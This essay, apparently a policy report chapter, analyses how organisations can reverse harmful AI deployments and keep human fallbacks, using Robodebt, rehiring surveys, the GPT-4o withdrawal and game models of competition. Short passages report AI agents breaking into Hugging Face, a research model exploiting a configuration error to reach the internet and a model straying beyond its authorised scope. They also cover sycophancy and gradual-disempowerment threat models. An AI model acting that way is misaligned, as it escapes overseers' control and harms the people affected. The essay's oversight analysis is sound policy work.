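When one of these checks finds a serious error, the organisation has to stop the harm, keep the service going and repair what it can. A full reversal has six steps. A warning triggers a review, somebody decides what to do, and the organisation withdraws some or all of the system. People or another system then take over the work, staff recheck past decisions, and the organisation makes amends to those it harmed.

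The larger benefits office from the discussion of fallbacks decides 10,000 claims a month. Twenty caseworkers decide 2,000 without AI, and another 16 handle the remaining 8,000 with the AI system. If the system wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the claims it decides, a much worse error than the smaller office had, 160 claims a month will be wrongly refused.

### The trigger and the decision

The office's own checks might trigger a reversal, for example if a month of telephone calls to refused claimants gives bad results. But warnings also come from outside, and they often reach someone too junior to act on them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry into an Australian welfare scheme, recommended that the welfare agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. A tribunal might, for example, overturn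 one of the benefits office's refusals for a reason that applies to hundreds of others.

The commission also said that officials who receive draft legal advice should, within three months, either have it finalised or record why they did not. The office could apply the same rule to any serious warning about its AI system, requiring the director either to act by a set date or to sign a statement of reasons for carrying on. That statement would give an inspector more to examine later than an ignored email would.

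Before anyone changes the system, the office should save the model version, the instructions and the decision logs. Staff will need them to work out whom the system harmed, and a hurried repair could overwrite them.

### Why to start with a partial reversal

The director could have caseworkers check every AI refusal and let the approvals stand. If caseworkers would refuse 30 per cent of these claims, the AI refuses 32 per cent, or 2,560 a month. If a check takes a quarter as long as a full decision, one caseworker can check 400 refusals a month, so seven could check them all. The office could move seven caseworkers from the human stream for a few months, which would leave 700 less urgent claims a month waiting, or it could call in former staff.

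Full withdrawal would require 64 more caseworkers than the office has, and recruiting and training them would take about 18 months. Meanwhile, the partial reversal would stop most of the harm. If the checks caught nine in ten wrong refusals, 288 would get through in those 18 months, compared with 2,880 without checks. People whose claims the AI approves would still get their money quickly. If the suspicion turned out to be mistaken, the office would have lost only some staff time, so the director can order the checks before the investigation is complete.

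Checking the AI's decisions works only if the checks cover the decisions that do the harm. At a clinic where an AI system decides which patients can safely go home, the dangerous mistake is approving a patient who should stay, so staff need to check the approvals. Caseworkers who check decisions on claims also have to telephone the claimants, because rereading the forms would miss the same errors the AI missed.

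The office may also settle for a partial reversal and put off deciding what to do next. The director should set a date for deciding whether to repair the system, replace it or return to caseworkers, and the checks should continue until then. If the law does not allow a machine to make the decision, or the method itself is unlawful, a partial reversal is not enough and the office has to stop using the system.

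### What each month of delay costs

The total harm is again the rate of wrong refusals multiplied by the delay. The table uses invented figures and splits the delay into the time taken to notice the problem, decide what to do and act. In the second row, the office keeps no stream of claims for people to decide, so the AI decides all 10,000 and no staff have the recent practice needed to take over.

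| Office | Wrong refusals a month | Months to notice | Months to decide | Months to act | Total wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a human stream | 160 | 24 | 6 | 2 | 5,120 |
| Without one | 200 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 9,600 |
| With a human stream, noticing sooner | 160 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 3,200 |
| With a human stream, checking refusals while the director decides | 160 | 24 | None | 2 | 4,160 |

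The human stream prevents 4,480 wrong refusals. Faster action prevents 2,560 of these, and giving the AI fewer claims to decide prevents the other 1,920. The totals hold only if the office's action stops every wrong refusal, which is optimistic if the action is a partial reversal.

The 18 months in the second row may be too pessimistic, because the office might not need its full staff back before acting. If training enough people to check refusals took only six months, the total would fall to 7,200.

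With the human stream in place, a month saved at any stage prevents 160 wrong refusals. Noticing sooner requires better monitoring and acting sooner requires trained staff, but deciding sooner may require only a deadline and a director willing to act on incomplete evidence. Precautionary checks could prevent 960 wrong refusals without any improvement in detection (fourth row).

### Going back over past decisions

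By the time the office with a human stream acts, its system has refused 81,920 claims, 5,120 of them wrongly. Ten caseworkers checking 4,000 a month between them would need more than 20 months to review them all. If a screen could flag a fifth of the refusals, and that fifth contained 80 per cent of the errors, the same ten people could find about 4,100 of the wrong refusals in just over four months. They should then check the rest, since the screen may miss people whose forms look ordinary.

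Within each group, the office should start with people it can still protect from further harm, such as those facing eviction. It should telephone them as well as write, because many may not answer a letter. If a person's file shows what the office owes them, the office should pay without asking for a new application.

If the office is also reclaiming money based on the system's decisions, it should pause collection during the review. The Royal Commission recommended a similar rule for welfare debts, under which the agency would not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, as far as the law allows.

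### Who gets public systems cancelled

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled automated decision systems. In 31 of them, the system had been in use. Nine others ended after a pilot, three ended during development, and 18 were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, so the 31 are the best evidence about reversals.

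An agency's own doubt that the system worked was the most common factor, playing a part in half of the 61 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19, and many cases involved several of these factors. Pressure from outside the agency mattered more once a system was in use. Of those 31 systems, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge, and 17 cancellations involved critical media coverage.

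Some of this pattern may come from how the researchers found their cases. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and public documents, so they would probably have missed a system that an agency quietly dropped. They also looked for cancellations, which leaves out failed campaigns and abandoned internal attempts. Eight of the ten legal challenges they found had succeeded, but a new claimant would not necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of winning. People don't campaign or sue over harms that nobody notices, so the study can't show how often organisations correct errors like the benefits office's.

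A few of the cases suggest how to make a reversal easier. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried a system for predicting crime, commissioned an independent review and decided not to continue. Indiana had a much harder time with a system that left thousands of people without food stamps, medical cover or other benefits. The supplier expected the state to keep to the contract even though the system did not work as promised, and the two sides fought a long and expensive court case. A contract should let the customer suspend a system on evidence of harm, without first proving that the supplier broke its promises.

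After switching off MiDAS's automatic fraud findings, Michigan also passed a law in 2017 that required staff to assess fraud manually. Such a law helps prevent a later manager from undoing the reversal to recover the savings, though it would also hinder the adoption of a better system.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a government can keep using a system after repeated warnings. The scheme tried to recover welfare overpayments by taking a person's yearly income from tax records, spreading it evenly over the year and comparing the result with what the person had declared each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to disprove the debt or pay it. As in Michigan, averaging could wrongly count against people with irregular work. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but an institution could ignore warnings about an AI system in the same way.

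LSJ, a legal magazine, Lawyers Weekly and a summary of the inquiry by Australia's banking regulator, APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), describe these warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Legal advice to the social services department finds that averaging income does not accord with the law | No evidence that the department told the agency designing the scheme |
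| Late 2016 | Heavy public criticism | The government carries on |
| January 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opens an inquiry | Officials mislead it, and its findings later serve to defend the scheme |
| March 2017 | A tribunal finds the method unlawful | The departments do not examine the ruling or take it further |
| August 2018 | Outside lawyers' advice casts doubt on the scheme's legality | The social services department does not pass it on |
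| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, finds no proper legal basis for the debts | The agency running the scheme waits six weeks to tell the social services department |

In November 2019, 32 months after the tribunal's ruling and five years after the first legal advice, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) dates the end of the whole scheme to mid-2020 and attributes it to a Federal Court finding that the scheme was unlawful. Ministers from the government that replaced the one responsible wrote the foreword, so they had a political reason to be harsh. According to the inquiry, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017. The response cites evidence to the inquiry that there were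 about 220,000 reviews of welfare recipients before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, so about four in five took place after the problems were apparent.

Nearly all of the delay in stopping Robodebt was in deciding to stop it. The problem was comparatively easy to detect, because everyone who received a demand for money knew about it and many complained. Ministers also did not have to train a new workforce before ending the scheme. A better fallback would therefore have done little for the victims, who needed someone with the authority to stop the scheme to take the warnings seriously. The benefits office could face delays both before and after a decision to stop, because its wrong refusals are harder to see and its caseworkers are harder to replace.

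Repayment has taken even longer than the decision. In 2020 the government cancelled the debts it had raised through averaging and settled a class action. According to LSJ, it refunded more than A$720 million for about 430,000 debts. People received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, but their lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. The law firm administering the new settlement expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped averaging.

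Only eligible people who registered by May 2026 can receive the new compensation. A benefits office that relied on registration would probably miss many of the people it had wrongly refused, because they have trouble with forms.

The New Daily (2026) reports that the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, although its designers had expected it to recover more than A$1 billion. It also reports that some people went without food or took their own lives as a result of the scheme, harms that no settlement can reverse.

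### Rehiring after job cuts

Employers sometimes restore jobs that they cut after introducing AI. Robert Half, a recruitment company, words a widely repeated figure for how many do so differently in two of its publications. *Navigating the AI era* gives it as 32 per cent of those who eliminated positions after implementing AI. *The AI hiring paradox* gives it as "3 in 10 employers", which sounds like a share of all employers.

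The narrower version is almost certainly right, because WPXI, a US television station, also reports the 32 per cent figure as a share of hiring managers who had eliminated positions. If a fifth of managers had cut jobs because of AI, 32 per cent of them would be only about 6 per cent of all managers.

A separate Robert Half survey of 1,365 Canadian hiring managers found a similar share, 34 per cent of those who had cut positions. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reports that their two most common reasons, at 38 per cent each, were that AI needed more human oversight than expected and that demand for the business had grown. Thirty-six per cent said the jobs needed knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, and 35 per cent mentioned new risk or compliance concerns.

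These figures do not measure how often firms reverse an AI deployment. A company that needs more staff because it has more customers may be satisfied with its AI system. A company that hires people to check the system's output has kept the system. The surveys also count restored positions, which new recruits might fill without the experience of the people who left. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has a reason to publicise the trend.

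Canadian HR Reporter also describes a 2025 survey by Orgvue, in which 39 per cent of business leaders had cut jobs because of AI. Of those, 55 per cent, or about a fifth of all the leaders surveyed, called it the wrong decision. The figures do not show how many of them hired anyone back.

Hiring records may be no more reliable than managers' answers. Axios's *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that the workforce software company Visier found a rise in companies rehiring people they had laid off. However, Visier's data cover layoffs in general, and one of its executives called AI a "very convenient explanation for layoffs". If a company blames AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, its later rehiring is weak evidence of whether the AI worked.

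In all these surveys, an employer has to notice a problem before correcting it. Managers can see exhausted staff or a shortage of workers, but they are less likely to restore a job because an AI system gives slightly worse answers to customers who never complain.

### Users who want the system back

Users resisted OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The removal was a product change rather than a response to a newly discovered harm, and was separate from the quick rollback of a sycophantic GPT-4o update that April.

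OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work, including creative work, to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing responses.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time the removal went ahead. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates how many people cared about GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, 0.1 per cent would be 500,000.

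The second attempt had several advantages. Users had almost six months after the first withdrawal to try the alternatives, and OpenAI said it had improved the newer models. The retirement was also only partial. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that developers can still use the models through its programming interface, so anyone able to build a chatbot on that interface could keep talking to GPT-4o.

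An organisation that withdraws a system people are attached to can copy some of this by giving notice, helping users save their histories and offering a replacement they have had time to try. But if the system is doing harm, six months is a long time to leave it running. The organisation might instead stop new sign-ups at once, remove the harmful features and give existing users a shorter, fixed period to leave, with human support for anyone who relies heavily on the system.

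User protest is a poor guide to whether withdrawing an AI system is right. People who enjoy a flattering chatbot will ask for it back, and they may include people it has slowly made more dependent. The company should listen to what users say they would lose, but it needs separate evidence of how the system has affected them.

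## Whether competition wears these practices down

A public benefits office can keep spare caseworkers as long as the government pays for them. A private company that keeps spare staff has to charge more or earn less than a rival that doesn't. Some researchers argue that this competitive pressure will eventually remove human fallbacks from most of the economy.

### The argument that it will

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, and that this protection will weaken as AI replaces that work. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen. Companies that keep strict human oversight will be slower than those that let AI decide, and will lose business to them. Investors will prefer companies that can copy a model to those that have to train people for years. The law adds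 to the pressure because employers have tax and safety obligations for their staff but few for their software.

Human capacity can shrink before a company adopts AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, employers stop training for it and workers choose other careers. A benefits office might stop taking on trainees two years before its AI system arrives, and a dependence review that used launch day as its baseline would miss that loss.

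Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) add in *Superintelligence Strategy* that dependence on AI reinforces itself. When AI-run companies set the pace, others need more AI to keep up, and the people overseeing it fall further behind. Eventually a society cannot switch off its AI without losing its livelihood, much as it cannot switch off its power grid.

If they are right, a fallback takes more labour relative to using AI, even when nobody loses any skill. At the larger benefits office, a caseworker decides 100 claims a month without AI and 500 with it. If a better AI system raised the second figure to 1,000, a claim decided without AI would take ten times as much labour as one decided with it, up from five times as much.

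Both arguments are about incentives, and neither relies on data on how many companies have dropped their fallbacks. The added cost of keeping a fallback drives a company out of business only if its customers care more about price than about what the fallback protects.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes a similar worry about teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

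Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. In return, it accepts an extra ε chance of disaster in the one race in *n* that it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

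If this comes to 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. A high μ means that ability decides the race and that cutting corners gains little. With μ at 2, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
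| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity between them both raise the risk here. So does more information about rivals' capabilities, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This result doesn't extend to information about safeguards, so it is not an argument against letting outsiders inspect them.

In some cases, adding teams lowers the risk. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

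The model fits the laboratories that build AI better than the companies that use it, because it has a single prize, whereas a company that loses some customers this year can win them back next year. But μ has a rough counterpart in ordinary markets. If customers choose mainly by quality, a company gains little by dropping its non-AI fallback to cut its price.

### Two companies and a fallback

Suppose two companies screen tenants for landlords, and both use AI to do it. Each could keep enough trained staff to take over if the AI turned out to be rejecting good tenants. This fallback costs 4 (in millions of dollars a year) and spares the company an expected loss of 5, because landlords would leave if it could not correct the error. But a company that keeps a fallback while its rival doesn't also loses 2 in profit to the rival, which can charge less. Compared with a market in which neither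 has a fallback, a company's results are:

| | Rival keeps its fallback | Rival drops its fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its fallback | 1 | −1 |
| Company drops its fallback | 2 | 0 |

Each company does better by dropping its fallback, whatever its rival does. So both drop it and get a payoff of 0, although each would get 1 if both kept it. A binding agreement to keep the fallbacks would solve this, and both companies should want one.

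A weaker remedy might work if the rival did not gain the lost profit, for instance because landlords went back to screening tenants themselves. Dropping the fallback while the rival kept one would then earn a company 0 instead of 2. Each company would keep its fallback as long as it trusted the other to keep its own, and published drill results might be enough to create that trust.

The problem changes if most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose the fallback costs the company 4 but prevents only 3 in losses to it, because landlords rarely hear about good tenants they never met, and prevents 6 in losses to rejected tenants. The fallback would then have a net benefit of 5, but even a company with no rival would drop it to save 1. An agreement between the two companies would not help, since both prefer to have no fallback. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that companies adopt a risky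 technology too fast when they ignore harm to others.

Competition still makes this second problem harder to solve. A company without a rival would keep the fallback if it had to bear slightly more than 1 of the tenants' 6, while a company with a rival would keep it only if it had to bear slightly more than 3.

A manager's short time horizon can have the same effect as pressure from a rival. If the error would take six years to surface and the manager expects to leave in three, the manager may ignore the loss of 5 and drop a fallback that would have paid for itself.

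### Promises that depend on rivals

Two leading AI developers have made parts of their safety policies depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

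Both companies were worried about the −1 in the table, the result of keeping a safeguard that a rival has dropped. OpenAI's provision does no harm if the company never uses it, but it means one developer's careless release could weaken another's safeguards.

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Anthropic also warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

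Some employers that use AI have rules that work against fallbacks more directly. In an April 2025 memo, Tobi Lütke, who runs the online shopping company Shopify, told his teams to show why AI could not do a job before they asked for more staff. A request for fallback staff would fail that test, because such staff would do work that AI already does. The rule applied to new requests, so it doesn't show that Shopify removed any existing fallback.

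### The pauses and delays of 2026

Both developers have nevertheless held back work at some disadvantage to themselves. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the company's concern to the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI software company, and to early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

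OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to attack its new defences and fixed the flaws they found. The company also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

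Anthropic then postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Pretraining is the most expensive stage of building a model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 other employees were following, although smaller research projects continued.

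Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check this delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing new Claude models to customers, on 22 September and 9 November. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its interests, and sometimes doesn't.

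Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. A major index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay. Investors may have approved of the caution or expected it to cost very little.

These episodes show that companies sometimes make costly safety decisions despite competition. But OpenAI's pauses and its shelved release followed problems it could already see, such as an agent on the internet or a failed test. A value error at a benefits office might produce no visible sign for years. The pauses also lasted between 11 days and a few weeks, which is far too short for slow harm to appear.

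Pauses in development also can't show whether organisations that use AI keep their fallbacks. While Anthropic delays its next model for six weeks, a hospital could dismiss every clerk who knows how to work without AI.

### Companies that use AI

Most US companies have been slow to adopt AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reports that adoption rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the Census Bureau's measure. The slow pace is some comfort, because an organisation that needs to rebuild its staff can still find people elsewhere who do the work without AI. But companies that have not adopted AI have not yet had to decide whether to pay for a fallback, so these figures do not show whether adopters will pay for one.

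Airlines compete hard on price, yet they still pay to train and test pilots to fly when the automation fails. Banks in the European Union also have to plan how they would leave the suppliers of their critical technology, under a law that has applied since January 2025. These practices have survived in competitive industries because regulators impose them on every company, so no airline can undercut the others by dropping its pilots' training.

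There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison with aviation. An air crash kills many people at once and in public, which makes a strict rule easier to pass and defend, but an error whose harm is spread over several years may never create that pressure. A rule that keeps people in their roles can also fail to preserve everything they need to know, as Casner and colleagues' tests of pilots suggest.

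### Which practices are most exposed

The pressure depends on how much a practice benefits the company that pays for it. The judgements below follow from the incentives and are not measurements:

| Practice | What the company gains | Likely result without outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Portability | A better price, because it can threaten to leave | Survives, although the current supplier resists |
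| Rollout stages of days or weeks | Early warning of crashes and embarrassing failures | Survive |
| Rollout stages of a year or more | Knowledge that its rivals can use too | Shrink |
| Small holdout groups | A measure of how the system affects revenue | Survive if they measure something the company can sell |
| Staff to cover a short outage | It can keep trading | Survive in part |
| Staff to cover a reversal lasting months | Very little in most years | Disappear early |
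| Human approval of agents' actions | Fewer expensive mistakes | Weakens as agents get faster |
| Expiry dates for deployments | A review that might bring bad news | Few companies adopt them |

Portability is the practice most likely to survive competition, because buyers want it and so do suppliers hoping to replace the current one. A rival supplier might convert a customer's records for free to win the contract. But portability does little about an error that many models share.

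Long rollout stages and spare human capacity are the practices least likely to survive competition. If the smaller benefits office were a private company, spending 18 months at half use would cost it about 30 salaries in savings it could have made sooner, while every other user of the system could learn from the results for free. Spare staff are even harder to justify in a yearly budget, because they produce no visible benefit in a year when nothing goes wrong.

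Competition can also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want the job, which could mislead other companies about its importance.

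Competition favours practices that people can see. A bank's customers notice whether a person answers the telephone, so banks may compete to offer that, but customers can't tell whether the person could decide anything with the AI switched off.

### Rules, purchasing terms and liability

A rule binding both tenant-screening companies would solve either version of their problem. If the fallback saves a company 3 and tenants 6, the rule costs each company only 1, because neither can take profit from the other by dropping its fallback. Tenants gain 6 from each company.

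Amodei now argues for binding rules on AI developers. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, quotes him as saying that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he proposes:

- Developers would assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
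- Government bodies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Safety standards would rise with a model's capability, and the authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that fell short.

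These rules could reduce the number of errors that reach users. But all five concern the companies that build frontier models, so a country could adopt them and still allow an employer to dismiss everyone able to work without AI. Fallbacks need separate rules for organisations that use AI, at least in essential services.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A similar objection has some force against compulsory exit rehearsals, which could cost a small company almost as much as a large one. It is weaker against a rule that people must decide some cases, because that cost varies with the organisation's size.

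The larger difficulty is passing such rules and keeping them. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace in September 2026, the United States had no new law. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies that profit from replacing people will use some of the money to influence policy, so the institutions that write the rules face the same pressure as the companies.

A government can act sooner through its purchasing. If it asks every bidder to include a tested way to leave the system and the cost of a staffed fallback, no bidder loses the contract by offering them. US memorandum M-25-22 already asks agencies to seek contract terms on portability. This affects only companies that sell to the government, and it fails if officials choose the cheapest bid without checking whether the fallback exists.

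Liability would make a company pay for harm to others. In the tenant example, a competing company would keep its fallback only if it expected to pay more than 3 in damages for dropping it. The rejected tenants lose 6, so full compensation would be more than enough if they always won it. But if only one in four could discover and prove the error, the company would expect to pay 1.5 and would drop the fallback. Courts would have to award more than 12, over twice the actual loss, to change its decision. Liability is therefore weakest against errors that surface slowly, unless the law also requires companies to keep the records that victims need.

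Amodei would keep developers civilly liable if they fail to take proper care, even when they follow the safety rules. This is sensible, because people writing a rule this year can't anticipate every value error that will appear over the next ten years.

Insurers could help by charging less to companies with tested fallbacks. An insurer will offer a discount only if the fallback reduces the claims it expects to pay, so insurance cannot protect rejected tenants unless the company is liable to them. Insurers also have little experience to draw on when pricing a harm that takes years to appear. If many of their customers use the same model, one error could produce thousands of claims at once, and an insurer might exclude AI errors from its policies.

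### Agreements between laboratories and between states

Laboratories could agree to be more careful. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four largest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit output, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence pourrait les rattraper*, reports that American specialists fear it would be illegal.

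Six days after the endorsements, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact. In *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*, Hetzscholdt (2026) thinks the public evidence suggests coordination but does not prove an unlawful cartel. His post names ChatGPT-5.6 as its author, so its legal analysis deserves some caution.

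People also disagree about whether the laboratories need an antitrust exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. An agreement to keep tested fallbacks would probably be easier to defend than one to slow down, because it does not limit how much anyone produces. But it would still help only where the companies bear most of the harm.

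The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, avoids some of these problems because it commits the companies to very little. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, in which each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

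The board committee could be useful, since serious warnings often fail to reach anyone with the authority to act on them. But a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, and in the tenant example it would still gain 1 by dropping a safeguard that its rival kept. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. The four commitments also concern the companies' own models, and would not require a customer to keep any staff.

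Agreements between states also have to be verifiable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary halt to AI development would fail because militaries want the most dangerous capabilities and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects that could give one side dominance.

Fallbacks are a more promising goal for states than a halt, because a country benefits from its own fallbacks even if its rivals have none. If hostile states might sabotage each other's data centres, a government has a military reason to make sure hospitals and benefits offices can work without AI. But it would probably prepare for attacks lasting days or weeks, while correcting an error in an AI system's values could take many months.

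Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. The pact's definition of control would need to cover whether services can continue without AI, as well as who has authority over it. Otherwise a government could comply by giving officials the power to switch off systems that its hospitals and benefits offices cannot work without.
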